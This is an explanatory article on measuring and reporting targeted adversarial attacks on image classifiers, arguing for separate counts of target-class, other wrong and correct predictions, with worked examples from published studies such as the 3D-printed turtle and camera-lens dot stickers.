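# Reporting targeted adversarial attacks: how often the model gives the target class, another wrong class or the correct answer

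## What a targeted attack claims, and why one success rate cannot show it

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Researchers often attack classifiers that choose among the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. An adversarial perturbation is a change to the picture, often too slight to mislead a person, computed to make the classifier mislabel it. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a photograph of an elephant. The model labels it correctly before the perturbation and, with high confidence, as a clock afterwards.

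One such photograph doesn't show whether anyone was aiming for the label "clock". Any wrong label will do in an untargeted attack, whereas in a targeted attack the attacker chooses one wrong label beforehand, the target class, and tries to get the model to give it. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, Dong, Fu and colleagues write the two goals as C(x′) ≠ y and C(x′) = y\*, where C is the classifier, x′ the altered input, y the true class and y\* the target class. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, makes the same distinction in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) give an older and more detailed list of goals in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*. The goals are lowering the model's confidence, causing any misclassification, forcing a chosen class with an input made up for the purpose,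 and forcing a chosen class by altering a particular existing input. Researchers now mostly use "targeted attack" to mean altering an existing input to get a chosen class.

Some attacks alter the file that the classifier reads, while others alter something physical before a camera takes the picture. NIST mentions printed eyeglass frames that mislead face recognition, and black and white stickers on road signs. Other researchers have altered a stop sign so that a detector reported a person or a sports ball, or have put a sticker on the camera lens. Physical attacks are harder to carry out because the perturbation has to keep working when the distance, angle and light change. They are also harder to score because every photograph of the object is a new input, and the model's output may differ for each one.

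A report that a targeted attack worked may contain any of three claims. The weakest is that the model errs more often with the perturbation present, which two error rates are enough to support. A stronger claim is that the perturbation causes the errors. Errors can have other causes, because models also make mistakes on clean inputs (the same image or scene without the perturbation), and photographs taken on different afternoons differ in light and angle as well as in whether a sticker is present. *SoundBreak* (2026), a study of audio attacks on models that take in sound, video and text, excludes the model's own mistakes by counting an attack as successful only if the model answered correctly before it and wrongly after. The strongest claim is that the perturbation produces a chosen output, so that the model returns "rifle" because the attacker picked "rifle". No number of errors can establish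 this, even if the tester has carefully traced them to the perturbation.

Papers usually sum up an attack in one figure, the attack success rate, but define it differently. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review, defines it in its table of terms as a misclassification rate. Papernot and colleagues reported 97% success on handwritten digits, counting only those the model classified as the chosen digit. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025), on recognising radio transmitters by their signals, gives two formulas for "success rate", one for any wrong label and one for the target label. *SAIPAS* (2025), on radar images, uses "fooling rate", "attack success rate" and "error rate" for the same quantity, the share of clean-correct inputs (those the model gets right without the perturbation)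 that the model gets wrong under attack. Dong and colleagues divide untargeted successes by the clean-correct inputs and targeted successes by all inputs, so a reader can't subtract one of their success rates from the other.

### The three counts

The way out is to sort every prediction once. Take N inputs, each with a true class, meaning the label or set of labels that the tester accepts as correct, and a target class outside it. Run the model on all N perturbed inputs. Each prediction is then correct, or equal to the target class, or some other class, and the three counts add up to N. Dividing each by N gives the correct rate c, the target rate t and the other rate o, with

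c + t + o = 1.

The misclassification rate m, which many papers call the fooling rate or the untargeted success rate, follows from these:

m = t + o = 1 − c.

Any two of c, t and o determine the third. If a paper gives only the target rate t, the misclassification rate m may lie anywhere from t to 1. If it gives only m, the target rate may lie anywhere from 0 to m.

In a hypothetical example, two attacks each alter a stop sign to make a model classify it as "speed limit", the target class. A tester scores each attack on 100 pictures.

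| Invented attack | Target | Other | Correct | Misclassification rate | Target share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0% | 40% | 60% | 100% |
| B | 60% | 40% | 0% | 100% | 60% |

Both attacks could be reported as "60% targeted success". Under attack A, the model either predicts "speed limit" or still recognises the stop sign. Under attack B, it never recognises the stop sign, and in 40 pictures it predicts another wrong class. The last column, the target count divided by all wrong predictions, is therefore 100% for A and 60% for B. The difference matters to anyone driving past the sign, because the model sometimes still recognises it under attack A but never does under attack B.

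Two attacks can also have nearly equal error rates but very different target rates, as published results show. *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models* (Filus and Cruz-Duarte, 2025) reports both a fooling rate and a targeted success rate for five attacks on three ImageNet classifiers. In one series of tests, the target was the label furthest in meaning from the true class, as judged by the language model BERT. On the classifier ResNet50V2, the SPSA attack changed the label of 95% of the images and the MIM attack changed 98%, but MIM reached the target on 86% of the images and SPSA on 0%, to the nearest whole number. On the classifier MobileNetV2, with targets close in meaning to the true class, a third attack, C&W, changed only 32% of the labels, but its targeted success rate was also 32%, so nearly all the changed labels were the target.

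Filus and Cruz-Duarte count any change of label as fooling, including a change from one wrong label to another, so their fooling rates are not quite misclassification rates. In one of their C&W results the targeted rate is a point higher than the fooling rate (0.28 against 0.27), which can happen only if the model already gave some images the target label before the attack. Their printed formula for the targeted rate also has a not-equal sign where, by their definition in words, it should have an equals sign. These issues do not cast doubt on the 86-point gap.

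A larger perturbation can even move targeted and untargeted success in opposite directions. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 classifiers and tested FGSM, an attack that alters the image in a single step. The targeted version reached the target less than 3% of the time in every setting. Larger perturbations lowered that rate further, but they did not lower the success rate of the untargeted version. When the attack took only ten smaller steps instead of one, the targeted rate became very good on all the models. A low targeted rate may therefore be due to the attack method and give little information about the model.

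### The turtle and the baseball

An early table with all three outcomes comes from Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, who made a 3D-printed turtle that an ImageNet classifier took for a rifle. An ordinary attack adjusts one image so as to raise the probability that the classifier gives to the target class. Move the camera a little and the effect often disappears. Athalye and colleagues optimised over many viewpoints at once. They worked on a digital model of the object and changed only the colours of its surface. At each step they drew a batch of random views, with the object turned, shifted, nearer or further off, differently lit, and with the colour errors of a 3D printer added. They then changed the surface so as to raise the average log-probability of the target class over the batch, minus a penalty for looking different from the original.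 In symbols, they maximised

E[log P(y\* | v(x′))] − λ · E[d(v(x′), v(x))],

where v is a random view, x and x′ are the original and altered surfaces, d measures the visible difference and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The first term contains the target class and nothing else. Nothing in the formula asks for wrong answers in general, so every "other" error is a by-product of the search for the target.

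Their measure of success, "adversariality", is the same as the target rate. It is the probability that the classifier gives the target class to a view drawn at random from the chosen range. They estimated it by drawing many views and calculating the share classified as the target, and they also reported the correct rate.

For the physical test, they printed a turtle and a baseball and chose each object's target class at random, "rifle" for the turtle and "espresso" for the baseball. They accepted any of ImageNet's five turtle classes as correct for the turtle. They then took 100 photographs of each object while walking around it and moving up and down. They do not call these viewpoints random, because no computer drew them from a stated distribution. The percentages therefore describe those photographs and might not hold for another photographer.

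| What the classifier saw | Target | Other | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed turtle, perturbed | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Printed baseball, perturbed | 59% | 31% | 10% |
| Both prints, unperturbed | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Simulated 3D objects, perturbed (mean of 200) | 83.4% | 15.5% | 1.1% |
| Simulated 3D objects, original | 0.01% | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| Flat images, perturbed (mean of 1,000) | 96.4% | 2.7% | 0.9% |
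| Flat images, original | 0.01% | 30.0% | 70.0% |

(The "other" figures in the last four rows are what remains after subtracting the two rates that Athalye and colleagues give.)

The two prints have similar misclassification rates, 98% for the turtle and 90% for the baseball, but the turtle's target rate is 23 points higher. About a third of the baseball's errors went to a class other than espresso, while about a sixth of the turtle's went to a class other than rifle. A paper that reported only the misclassification rates would have left out this difference.

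The printed objects give fairly strong evidence that the perturbation caused the errors. The unperturbed versions had the same shape and came from the same printing process, and the classifier labelled them correctly every time over what Athalye and colleagues call a large number of samples. For the simulated objects, the classifier was already wrong on about 31% of views of the originals, so the misclassification rate of 98.9% under attack overstates what the perturbation added. The target rate hardly has this problem, because the classifier gave the target class for only 0.01% of views of the originals.

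The simulated objects also give better evidence than the two printed ones that the attack can choose the output. Athalye and colleagues drew 20 random targets for each of 10 objects, and the average target rate was 83.4%. If the perturbations had only spoiled the picture, each object would have drifted towards the same few wrong classes whatever its target, and the average would have been low. Two prints with one target each cannot support that argument by themselves, although it would be a strange coincidence to draw "rifle" at random as the target and then get "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs.

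The target rate varied widely across the 200 combinations of object and target, with a standard deviation of 21.7 percentage points and a long tail of combinations that did much worse than the mean. For the flat images, the standard deviation was only 4.4 points. The printed baseball's rate of 59% is a little more than one standard deviation below the simulated mean, so it is not unusual. The 82% rate therefore describes only one turtle, and estimating a rate for the method requires testing many objects and many targets.

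### Who needs which number

An attacker who wants a specific action needs to know the target rate. The eyeglass frames in NIST's survey served two purposes, evading recognition and impersonating another person. The misclassification rate is enough for a wearer who only wants to go unrecognised, but one who wants to open a colleague's door needs the model to return that colleague, and any other wrong name is a failed attempt. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports that the distortion needed for a given success rate varies with the target class, so an average over random targets may overstate or understate the success of an attack aimed at one particular colleague.

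With only two classes, a targeted attack is the same as an untargeted one. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, point out that people who defend a malware detector may care only about malicious programs that pass as benign. A detector that labels programs only as malicious or benign has one possible wrong answer for each input, so the rate for other wrong classes is zero and the target rate equals the misclassification rate. Reporting all three counts becomes useful when there are at least three classes, and it matters a great deal when there are a thousand.

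A defender who fears any error should look at the correct rate first. If a car's classifier no longer recognises a stop sign, the car may fail to stop, whatever label the sign got instead. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) explain in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* that a defence that stops only targeted attacks is weaker than one that stops untargeted attacks, because the model may still give other wrong answers. The opposite holds for attacks, since one that can reach a chosen class is stronger than one that can only cause some error. Adversarial Logit Pairing is a training method whose inventors had tested it only against targeted attacks and claimed 27.9% correct answers under attack. Engstrom and colleagues ran a longer targeted attack on the publicly released model, which then gave the target class 98.6% of the time and the correct answer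 0.6% of the time, leaving 0.8% for all other classes. (The inventors replied that their own figure came from different, unreleased models.) With an untargeted attack, the correct rate fell to 0.1%. Because the 2018 note reports both the target rate and the correct rate, readers can see that the targeted attack almost always produced the chosen class and that the model was almost never correct.

Carlini and colleagues advise testers to use both kinds of attack, state which kind each number comes from, and also report accuracy on clean inputs. Clean accuracy can change how readers judge a defence. Dong and colleagues measured 49.0% clean accuracy for a model trained with Adversarial Logit Pairing, against 78.0% for an ordinary ImageNet classifier, so the defended model was wrong about half the time even without an attack.

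To find out what a perturbation does, a scientist needs all three counts and an experiment in which they can vary separately. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) ran such an experiment in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, with 38 people in place of the model. Each person saw an image for about 63 milliseconds and pressed one of two buttons, such as cat or dog. Some images were clean, some carried a perturbation computed to push a cat towards dog or a dog towards cat, and some carried the same perturbation turned upside down. The flipped perturbation has nearly the same statistics and degrades the image about as much, so a drop in accuracy caused only by poor image quality would appear with it too.

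In the remaining trials, neither button was correct. For example, a person might see an aeroplane perturbed towards dog and have to choose between cat and dog. Every answer in these trials is wrong, so the error rate does not measure the perturbation's effect, and the only useful measure is which wrong answer people choose. Elsayed and colleagues included this condition to test whether the perturbation controls the chosen class, separately from any harm it does to recognition.

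## Fixing the labels, the target and the images counted before the test

Changing the rules for sorting predictions into the three counts can move predictions from one count to another, even if the model and the attack stay the same. A tester who chooses the rules after seeing the results may unintentionally favor ones that make the attack look more successful. Testers therefore need to write down the accepted labels, the target and the list of images before running the model on any attacked images.

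### Which labels count as correct

ImageNet gives each picture a single label, but many pictures show objects from several classes. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all 50,000 pictures in the validation set, the part of ImageNet that researchers normally use for testing. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, that 33.3% of the pictures needed more than one label, and that 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. One picture originally labelled "computer mouse" also shows a keyboard, a space bar, a desk and a mobile phone, each of which has its own ImageNet class. If an attacker chooses "computer keyboard" as the target for this picture and the model outputs that class, the attack counts as a success under the original label, even though the picture does show a keyboard.

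Studies that relabel ImageNet disagree with one another, so relabelling doesn't fully settle which labels are correct. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, found that 57.2% of the validation pictures had been reviewed by more than one earlier study, but that the studies agreed on the labels for only 33% of the set. The earlier relabellings they list found several labels on between 11.0% and 21.6% of the pictures. Their own figure is higher because they began by asking annotators to mark every object. They later restricted the task to objects that stand out at first sight, since the labels for tiny objects depended on how hard each annotator looked. The share of pictures with several valid labels also depends on the test set. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) puts it at about 16%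 for the original validation set and 48% for ImageNetV2, a later collection built on the same classes. A tester therefore has to state which pictures and which labels were used.

Some classes are different names for the same thing. ImageNet, for example, has separate classes for laptops and notebook computers, and for "sunglass" and "sunglasses". Kisel and colleagues ran OpenCLIP, a model that matches pictures with class names, on the training pictures labelled "laptop". It classified 35.8% of them as "laptop" and 44.6% as "notebook". An attack from "laptop" to "notebook" would therefore have a target rate of nearly 45% on this model before any image was perturbed.

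The usual remedy is a list E of interchangeable pairs. If L is the set of labels that annotators gave to a picture, the accepted set is

A = L ∪ {b : {a, b} ∈ E for some a in L},

so that a picture labelled "laptop" also accepts "notebook". Volkov and colleagues score a prediction as correct if it belongs to this set. A targeted test needs the same treatment on the other side. If the target is "laptop" and the model answers "notebook", the tester who has accepted the pair as one class should count a hit. The target and its equivalents must then have no member in common with A, or some predictions will be both correct and on target and the three counts will add up to more than N. Where the two sets overlap, the tester drops the picture for that target or picks another target.

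The list of pairs doesn't catch targets that name a part of the object. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017) already pointed to such classes in ImageNet, for example "monitor" and "desktop computer", along with classes that are special cases of others, such as "coffee mug" and "cup". The space bar is a harder case. Nearly every picture of a keyboard shows one, so "space bar" is a true answer, but the labels aren't interchangeable because a picture of a space bar need not show a whole keyboard. A tester who wants the model to label a keyboard "space bar" can accept that label as correct for every keyboard on which the space bar is visible, which rules it out as a target. Alternatively, the tester can accept only "computer keyboard" as correct, count "space bar" as the target, and state that success means moving the model's answer from the whole object to a part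 of it, which is a weaker result than making it label a turtle as a rifle.

Pictures with no valid label also need a rule, and related papers from the same laboratory have used opposite rules. Volkov and colleagues leave these pictures out. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) relabelled 625 of the classes in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* and count every prediction on such pictures as correct, which affects 1,345 of their 31,250 pictures. That may be acceptable for measuring accuracy, but in a targeted test it would count hits on the target as correct answers. Leaving the pictures out is better here, provided they are also excluded from N.

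These problems can change a comparison between models. In tests by Volkov and colleagues, the new labels raise the accuracy of GPT-5.4, a model that takes in both text and images, from 72.5% to 77.6%. The accuracy of EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet itself, stays at about 91%. About five points of GPT-5.4's clean misclassification rate came from the old labels. The simplest way to avoid most of these problems is to test only on images that have exactly one label, the same in the old and new annotations. There are 28,685 such images, enough for almost any attack study, although models also classify them more accurately than the rest.

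### Choosing the target

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, distinguish three ways of choosing the target. In the average case, the tester picks it at random from the wrong classes. In the other two, the tester attacks every wrong class and reports the one that was easiest to reach (best case) or hardest to reach (worst case). "Best" and "worst" here mean best and worst for the attacker. The easiest target is the defender's worst case, so "easiest" and "hardest" are clearer terms.

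A "target rate" that counts the easiest target found for each image is a misclassification rate, and is weak evidence of control over which class the model gives. Carlini and Wagner note that an untargeted attack is a quicker way of trying every target and keeping the closest. They also point out that if a classifier is right only 80% of the time, the best-case attack needs no change on the other 20% of images. The rate also depends on how many classes the tester tried. AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, tries the nine wrong classes that the model scores highest. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) shows two ImageNet pictures on which AutoAttack fails, although attacks on the classes ranked 18th and 52nd succeed.

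Random targets give a fair average if there are enough of them. With few, the results depend heavily on chance, and *Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment* (2021) reports that random choice made its results fluctuate a great deal. Targets can instead be chosen by their rank in the model's scores for the clean image. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) introduced the lowest-ranked, or least likely, class as a target because untargeted attacks on ImageNet often produced uninteresting errors, such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. The least likely class is usually very different from the correct one, such as an aeroplane for a dog, so the error is hard to dispute.

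How much the choice of target class matters depends on the attack. In *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022), a strong attack reached the second most likely class on all of 100 images and the least likely class on 97, though the least likely class took about twice as many queries. For the attack in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025), success varied much more between classes on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. Against one classifier, it reached "bicycle" 95.3% of the time and "road" 14.6% of the time. The paper's explanation is that some classes depend on features, such as colour, that a perturbation can't easily imitate.

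A hand-picked target is the right choice when one particular answer causes the harm, as when a stop sign is read as a speed limit, but the result then holds only for that pair of classes. When a claim about a method rests on many pairs, the tester should report more than the mean, which can hide large differences between them. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality*, give both the success rate averaged over all targets and the rate for the hardest one. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, studied poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data and leaves the test image alone. They ran eight trials for each of 900 combinations of an aeroplane picture and a wrong class. The mean success rate was 78.94%, but 58.67% of the combinations succeeded in every trial and 17.44%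 succeeded in fewer than 40% of trials. Xu and colleagues conclude that evaluations should concentrate on the hardest cases. That suits a claim that an attack can reach any target, but a defender deciding what to protect first also needs to know the easiest cases.

However the tester chooses the target, they have to choose it before seeing the attacked predictions. Suppose there is no attack, but a dirty lens makes a model misclassify 40 of 100 photographs of a cup, 22 of them as "bucket". If the tester now names "bucket" as the target, the target rate is 22% and the target share of errors is 55%, which looks like a moderately good targeted attack. If the tester can name a different target for each photograph, every error counts as a hit and the rate of other wrong classes falls to zero.

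Real untargeted attacks make this mistake easy, because their errors cluster. *On the reversibility of adversarial attacks* (2022) examined DeepFool, an attack with no target, on a classifier of 365 kinds of scene. In 65.79% of cases, the wrong class was the one that the model had ranked second on the clean image. Someone who noticed this and then declared the second-ranked class to have been the target could report that two thirds of the errors were on target. (Declaring it in advance would be honest, but the tester would still have to show that a targeted attack reaches that class more often than DeepFool does.)

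Trying several targets and reporting only the best is a milder form of the same error. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* gives the rates for five CIFAR-100 targets. On the classifier where "bicycle" reached 95.3%, the mean over the five was 68.9%. Reporting only the "bicycle" rate would have overstated the attack's mean success rate by 26 points, even though the 95.3% is correct.

A tester can also raise the target rate by swapping difficult starting images for easier ones after a first run. *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer* (2021) describes an attack aimed at "snake" that succeeded on 84% of the monkey images and 32% of the clothing images. The paper notes that an attacker can use such differences to improve the odds of success.

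### Dividing by all inputs or by clean-correct inputs

With the labels, the target and the images fixed, the remaining choice is what to divide by. With x for the clean input and the other symbols as before, the target rate over all N inputs is

t(all) = #{C(x′) = y\*} / N,

where # stands for "the number of inputs for which". Over the clean-correct inputs it is

t(clean-correct) = #{C(x) ∈ A and C(x′) = y\*} / #{C(x) ∈ A}.

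Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 clean images correctly. Under attack, it gives the target class for 40 of those 80 and for 5 of the other 20. The target rate is 45/100 = 45% over all images and 40/80 = 50% over the clean-correct ones. Reporting 45/80 = 56% is a mistake, because the numerator includes images that the denominator leaves out.

Recent papers use both denominators. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* divides both targeted and untargeted successes by the total number of test signals. As printed, its targeted formula doesn't exclude signals that the target transmitter really sent. The study used ten transmitters, so if each sent a tenth of the test signals, a perturbation that did nothing would score about 10% on an accurate model. *SAIPAS* divides by the number of images classified correctly before the attack. It computes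 a rate for each class and averages the rates, giving every class equal weight. Its classifiers get between 98.8% and 99.7% of their test images right, so dividing by all images would hardly have changed the results.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use the clean-correct inputs for untargeted attacks and a different pool for targeted ones. For each target, they remove the inputs that belong to the target class and those that the model already assigns to it, but keep inputs that the model gets wrong in other ways. An input therefore can't count as a targeted success unless the attack changes the model's answer. However, the targeted and untargeted success rates have different denominators, as do those of Dong and colleagues.

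The all-inputs rate is the right one for estimating how often a system will give the target class in use, because a deployed model also receives difficult images. It also keeps N the same for every model in a comparison. The clean-correct rate is better for measuring how the attack affects images that the model classifies correctly without it, but the set of images then differs between models. Two models with clean accuracies of 60% and 90% will have clean-correct sets that differ in difficulty as well as size, so a fair comparison should use the images that both classify correctly.

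Readers also can't predict which rate will be higher. In the example, the images that were already wrong lower the all-inputs rate, but *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022), which tested attacks on commercial image-recognition services, found that perturbed versions of images already misclassified by the attacker's own model succeeded more often than the rest. If a tester reports the raw counts, here 40 of 80 and 5 of 20, readers can calculate whichever rate they need.

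### Unchanged is not the same as correct

A model may misclassify a clean image of a wolf as a husky and give the same wrong label under attack. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues list three definitions of an adversarial example that differ on whether this counts. The first requires the prediction to differ from the model's prediction on the clean image, the second from the true class of the altered image, and the third from the true class of the original image. They add that the three definitions nearly coincide when the model is accurate and the perturbation is small. The definitions diverge when clean accuracy is 80%, and a sticker large enough to hide the object may change the altered image's true class.

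The three-way breakdown follows the third definition. To see what the attack changed, a tester also needs the clean prediction for each input and a table comparing it with the prediction under attack. The table below uses the same 100 images, with invented figures for the cells that the example left open.

| Clean prediction | Correct under attack | Target under attack | Other under attack | Total |
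|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 30 | 40 | 10 | 80 |
| Target | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Other | 2 | 3 | 12 | 17 |
| Total | 32 | 45 | 23 | 100 |

The bottom row gives the ordinary breakdown of 32% correct, 45% target and 23% other. The cells above it show that the model gave the target class for two of the 45 hits even without the attack, so the attack moved 43 images to the target. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues' pool would leave out the three images in the "target" row, making the rate 43/97, or 44%, if none of the 100 images really belongs to the target class.

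The "other" total rises by only six, from 17 to 23, because eleven images entered that column and five left it, so the net change understates the attack's effect. Two of those five became correct, which sometimes happens when a perturbation pushes a misclassified image back across the decision boundary. Published figures can leave out such images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attack only the inputs that the model first got right, and calculate accuracy under attack as clean accuracy × (1 − success rate on clean-correct inputs). Here that gives 0.8 × (1 − 50/80) = 30%, while the correct rate with those two images included is 32%.

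The table doesn't show how many of the 12 images that were "other" both before and after the attack kept the same wrong label. If nine did, 41 predictions are unchanged (30 correct, 2 target, 9 other) and 59 have changed. Filus and Cruz-Duarte count any change of label as fooling, so by their definition the fooling rate is 59%. For the same attack on the same images, the misclassification rate is 68% over all inputs and 62.5% over clean-correct inputs.

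### Top-5 rules and confidence thresholds

So far, the prediction has been the class with the highest score, known as top-1. ImageNet studies often also report top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the true class is among the five highest scores. With top-5, the three outcomes of a targeted attack can overlap, because the true class and the target can both be in the top five. A picture of a keyboard may have "space bar" among its five highest scores before any attack, and a top-5 target rate would count that as a success. It is therefore better to use top-1 for the three counts. A tester who also wants top-5 results can add a separate table with four cells: only the true class in the top five, only the target, both, or neither.

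"Top-k" can also mean something much stricter. In *Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022), the attacker chooses a CIFAR-10 classifier's first k answers in order, for example "car", then "bird", then "frog" for a picture of an aeroplane. Success stayed above 95% on the model used to build the attack. On other models it was above 30% for k = 1 and fell close to 10% as k grew, which the paper gives as the level of a random model. That level fits a score that counts matches place by place, because with ten classes a random guess would get a whole ordered list of three right only once in 720 tries. This rule makes success harder, whereas a more lenient top-5 rule can only raise the target rate, so a paper that reports "top-k" success has to state which rule it used.

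A confidence threshold counts a prediction only if the model's score for it is high enough. This makes sense if the system acts only on confident answers, but the attacker can often influence the score. *Can Intelligent Hyperparameter Selection Improve Resistance to Adversarial Examples?* (2019) uses an attack with a setting for how confidently the model should give the target class. At zero, the attack looks for the smallest change that reaches the target, so many of its successes may fall below a threshold that a slightly larger change would have cleared. The tester should therefore fix the threshold and this setting together. A wide margin on one model doesn't guarantee success on another, since *Transfer Attacks Revisited* found that the gap between the adversarial class and the runner-up poorly predicted whether an attack would work on a different model.

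Predictions below the confidence threshold need their own column, "no answer", and still count toward N. Suppose 60 of the 100 predictions in the table pass the threshold, and 30 of those are for the target class. The target rate is 30%, but it would rise to 50% if the tester discarded the 40 uncertain predictions.

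## Ruling out generic damage with clean images and control perturbations

A model may label a perturbed picture of a keyboard "mouse" because the perturbation pushes it towards that class, or because "mouse" is its usual output for a degraded picture of a keyboard. Errors of the second kind are generic damage, because they would occur whichever target the attacker had chosen. The counts of target-class, other wrong and correct outputs for a single attack can be the same in both cases. To distinguish them, the tester also has to run the model on the clean scene and on control perturbations, which are changes of similar size and kind that were not optimised for the target class.

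### Dots on a camera lens

Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, attacked the camera instead of the object by sticking a transparent sheet printed with small coloured dots over the lens. Every picture then had the same faint, blurry spots, which a viewer would probably take for dust. They aimed to make a classifier give one chosen wrong label to every object in a class, for example to call any computer keyboard a mouse.

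They simulated a dot by blending its colour into the picture. A pixel with value x becomes

(1 − α) · x + α · γ, with α = α_max · exp(−d^β),

where γ is the dot's colour and α its opacity at that pixel. The opacity falls with d, the squared distance from the dot's centre divided by its squared radius, and β sets how sharply the edge fades. To make the simulation realistic, they fixed the camera in place, photographed the same view with and without a printed dot, and adjusted the simulated dot until it matched. After 50 dots they settled the radius, opacity and fading for good. The attack could then choose only where each dot went and which of ten colours it had.

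The search tried every point of a 45 × 45 grid in every colour, giving 20,250 options for each dot, and then fine-tuned the positions. It maximised the average of ℓ(true class) − ℓ(target class) over many pictures of the object, where ℓ is the model's loss, which is high when the model gives a class a low probability. With the usual loss, −log P, the difference equals log[P(target) / P(true)]. This increases as the target becomes more probable relative to the true class, but it includes no penalty if a third class is more probable than both.

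The classifier was ResNet-50, a widely used ImageNet network. The table gives the results for six simulated dots on ImageNet test pictures, as percentages in the order correct / target / other.

| True class → target | Clean | Six dots | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard → mouse | 85 / 0 / 15 | 48 / 36 / 16 | −37 / +36 / +1 |
| Street sign → guitar pick | 64 / 0 / 36 | 32 / 34 / 34 | −32 / +34 / −2 |
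| Street sign → 50 random targets (mean) | 64 / 0 / 36 | 18 / 33 / 49 | −46 / +33 / +13 |
| 50 classes → 50 targets (mean) | 74 / 0 / 26 | 42 / 31 / 27 | −32 / +31 / +1 |

Compared with the clean images, accuracy on keyboards fell by 37 points and the target rate rose by 36, so in net terms nearly all the lost accuracy went to "mouse". The target share of errors is only 69% (36 out of 52) because the errors include the 15% of keyboards that the model misread without any dots. For street signs with 50 random targets, accuracy fell by 46 points, of which 33 went to the target and 13 to other wrong classes.

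For the physical test, Li and colleagues printed six-dot stickers, filmed real objects through them from many angles and distances, and classified 1,000 frames of each video.

| Object filmed → target | Correct | Target | Other | Target share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard → mouse | 271 | 548 | 181 | 75% |
| Keyboard → space bar | 320 | 522 | 158 | 77% |
| Street sign → guitar pick | 194 | 605 | 201 | 75% |
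| Street sign → envelope | 222 | 525 | 253 | 67% |
| Coffee mug → candle | 330 | 427 | 243 | 64% |

The model gave the target class in most frames of four of the five videos. In the fifth, it called the coffee mug a candle in 427 frames, which was more than it classified correctly but less than half of the total.

The 49.6% success rate in the paper's abstract comes from ImageNet pictures of keyboards with ten simulated dots, not these videos. With one simulated dot, the model classified 27.9% of those pictures as "mouse", and the rate rose steadily as dots were added. The physical stickers had only six dots, because more would have been too conspicuous, and their mean target rate over the five videos was 52.5%.

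The printed stickers also produced the target class more often than the simulated dots. Six simulated dots made the model classify 36% of ImageNet keyboards as mice, while the printed sticker reached 54.8%. For the guitar pick, the figures are 34% and 60.5%. One keyboard on one desk may be an easier subject than a varied set of photographs. Part of the gap could also come from the filmed scene itself, but we can't tell how much from the video table, because it has no rows for the scene without a sticker or with a sticker of random dots.

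### Whether frequent hits rule out random noise

Li and colleagues knew that harmless changes such as rotations can fool a classifier, but they argue that the model gave the target class most of the time, so "this is not merely a manner of random noise fooling the classifier".

The argument is sound if noise spreads errors evenly. In the video of the keyboard with the "mouse" sticker, the model got 729 frames wrong and labelled 548 of them "mouse". If these errors were spread evenly over the 999 wrong classes, each class would get less than one frame. Even if they were spread over only 20 classes that resemble a keyboard, each would get about 36.

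Networks often don't spread their errors evenly across classes, though. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017) tested three networks and a group of people on pictures from 16 everyday categories. With strong noise added, two of the networks, AlexNet and GoogLeNet, classified practically every image as "bottle", while people still used all 16 categories about equally. A tester who had chosen "bottle" as the target would have recorded a nearly perfect targeted attack from noise alone. The overused category usually changed from one network or type of distortion to another, and it didn't match how common each category was in the training data. A tester therefore has to measure which class is overused with the same model and the same kind of disturbance.

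*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018) also found that networks' answers fall into only a few classes when the image is degraded. The networks' confidence rose again at some of the higher noise levels, so high confidence in the target class doesn't prove targeting either.

Recent models still assign a disproportionate share of corrupted pictures to a single class. In *Uniformity First*, Adachi, Yamaguchi and Hamagami (2025) tested OpenCLIP on ImageNet pictures with 15 kinds of artificial corruption. Its accuracy fell from 67% on the ordinary pictures to between 6% and 8% on three kinds of noise. Around 20% of the noisy pictures went to one class, compared with 0.1% if the predictions had been spread evenly across classes. Their explanation is that the model turns each picture into a point in an abstract space, and noise moves many of these points into the region that belongs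 to one class. *Panda* (2025), which proposes a method for reducing this bias, found the same kind of imbalance on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures.

*Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026) measured the imbalance over many networks and distortions, using 16 categories. The three classes most often chosen in error accounted for 63% of the networks' errors and 41% of people's. An even spread over the 15 wrong categories would give 20%. The most common wrong class again depended on the distortion. Ordinary convolutional networks put a far larger share of their errors in one class than networks trained on noisy pictures did.

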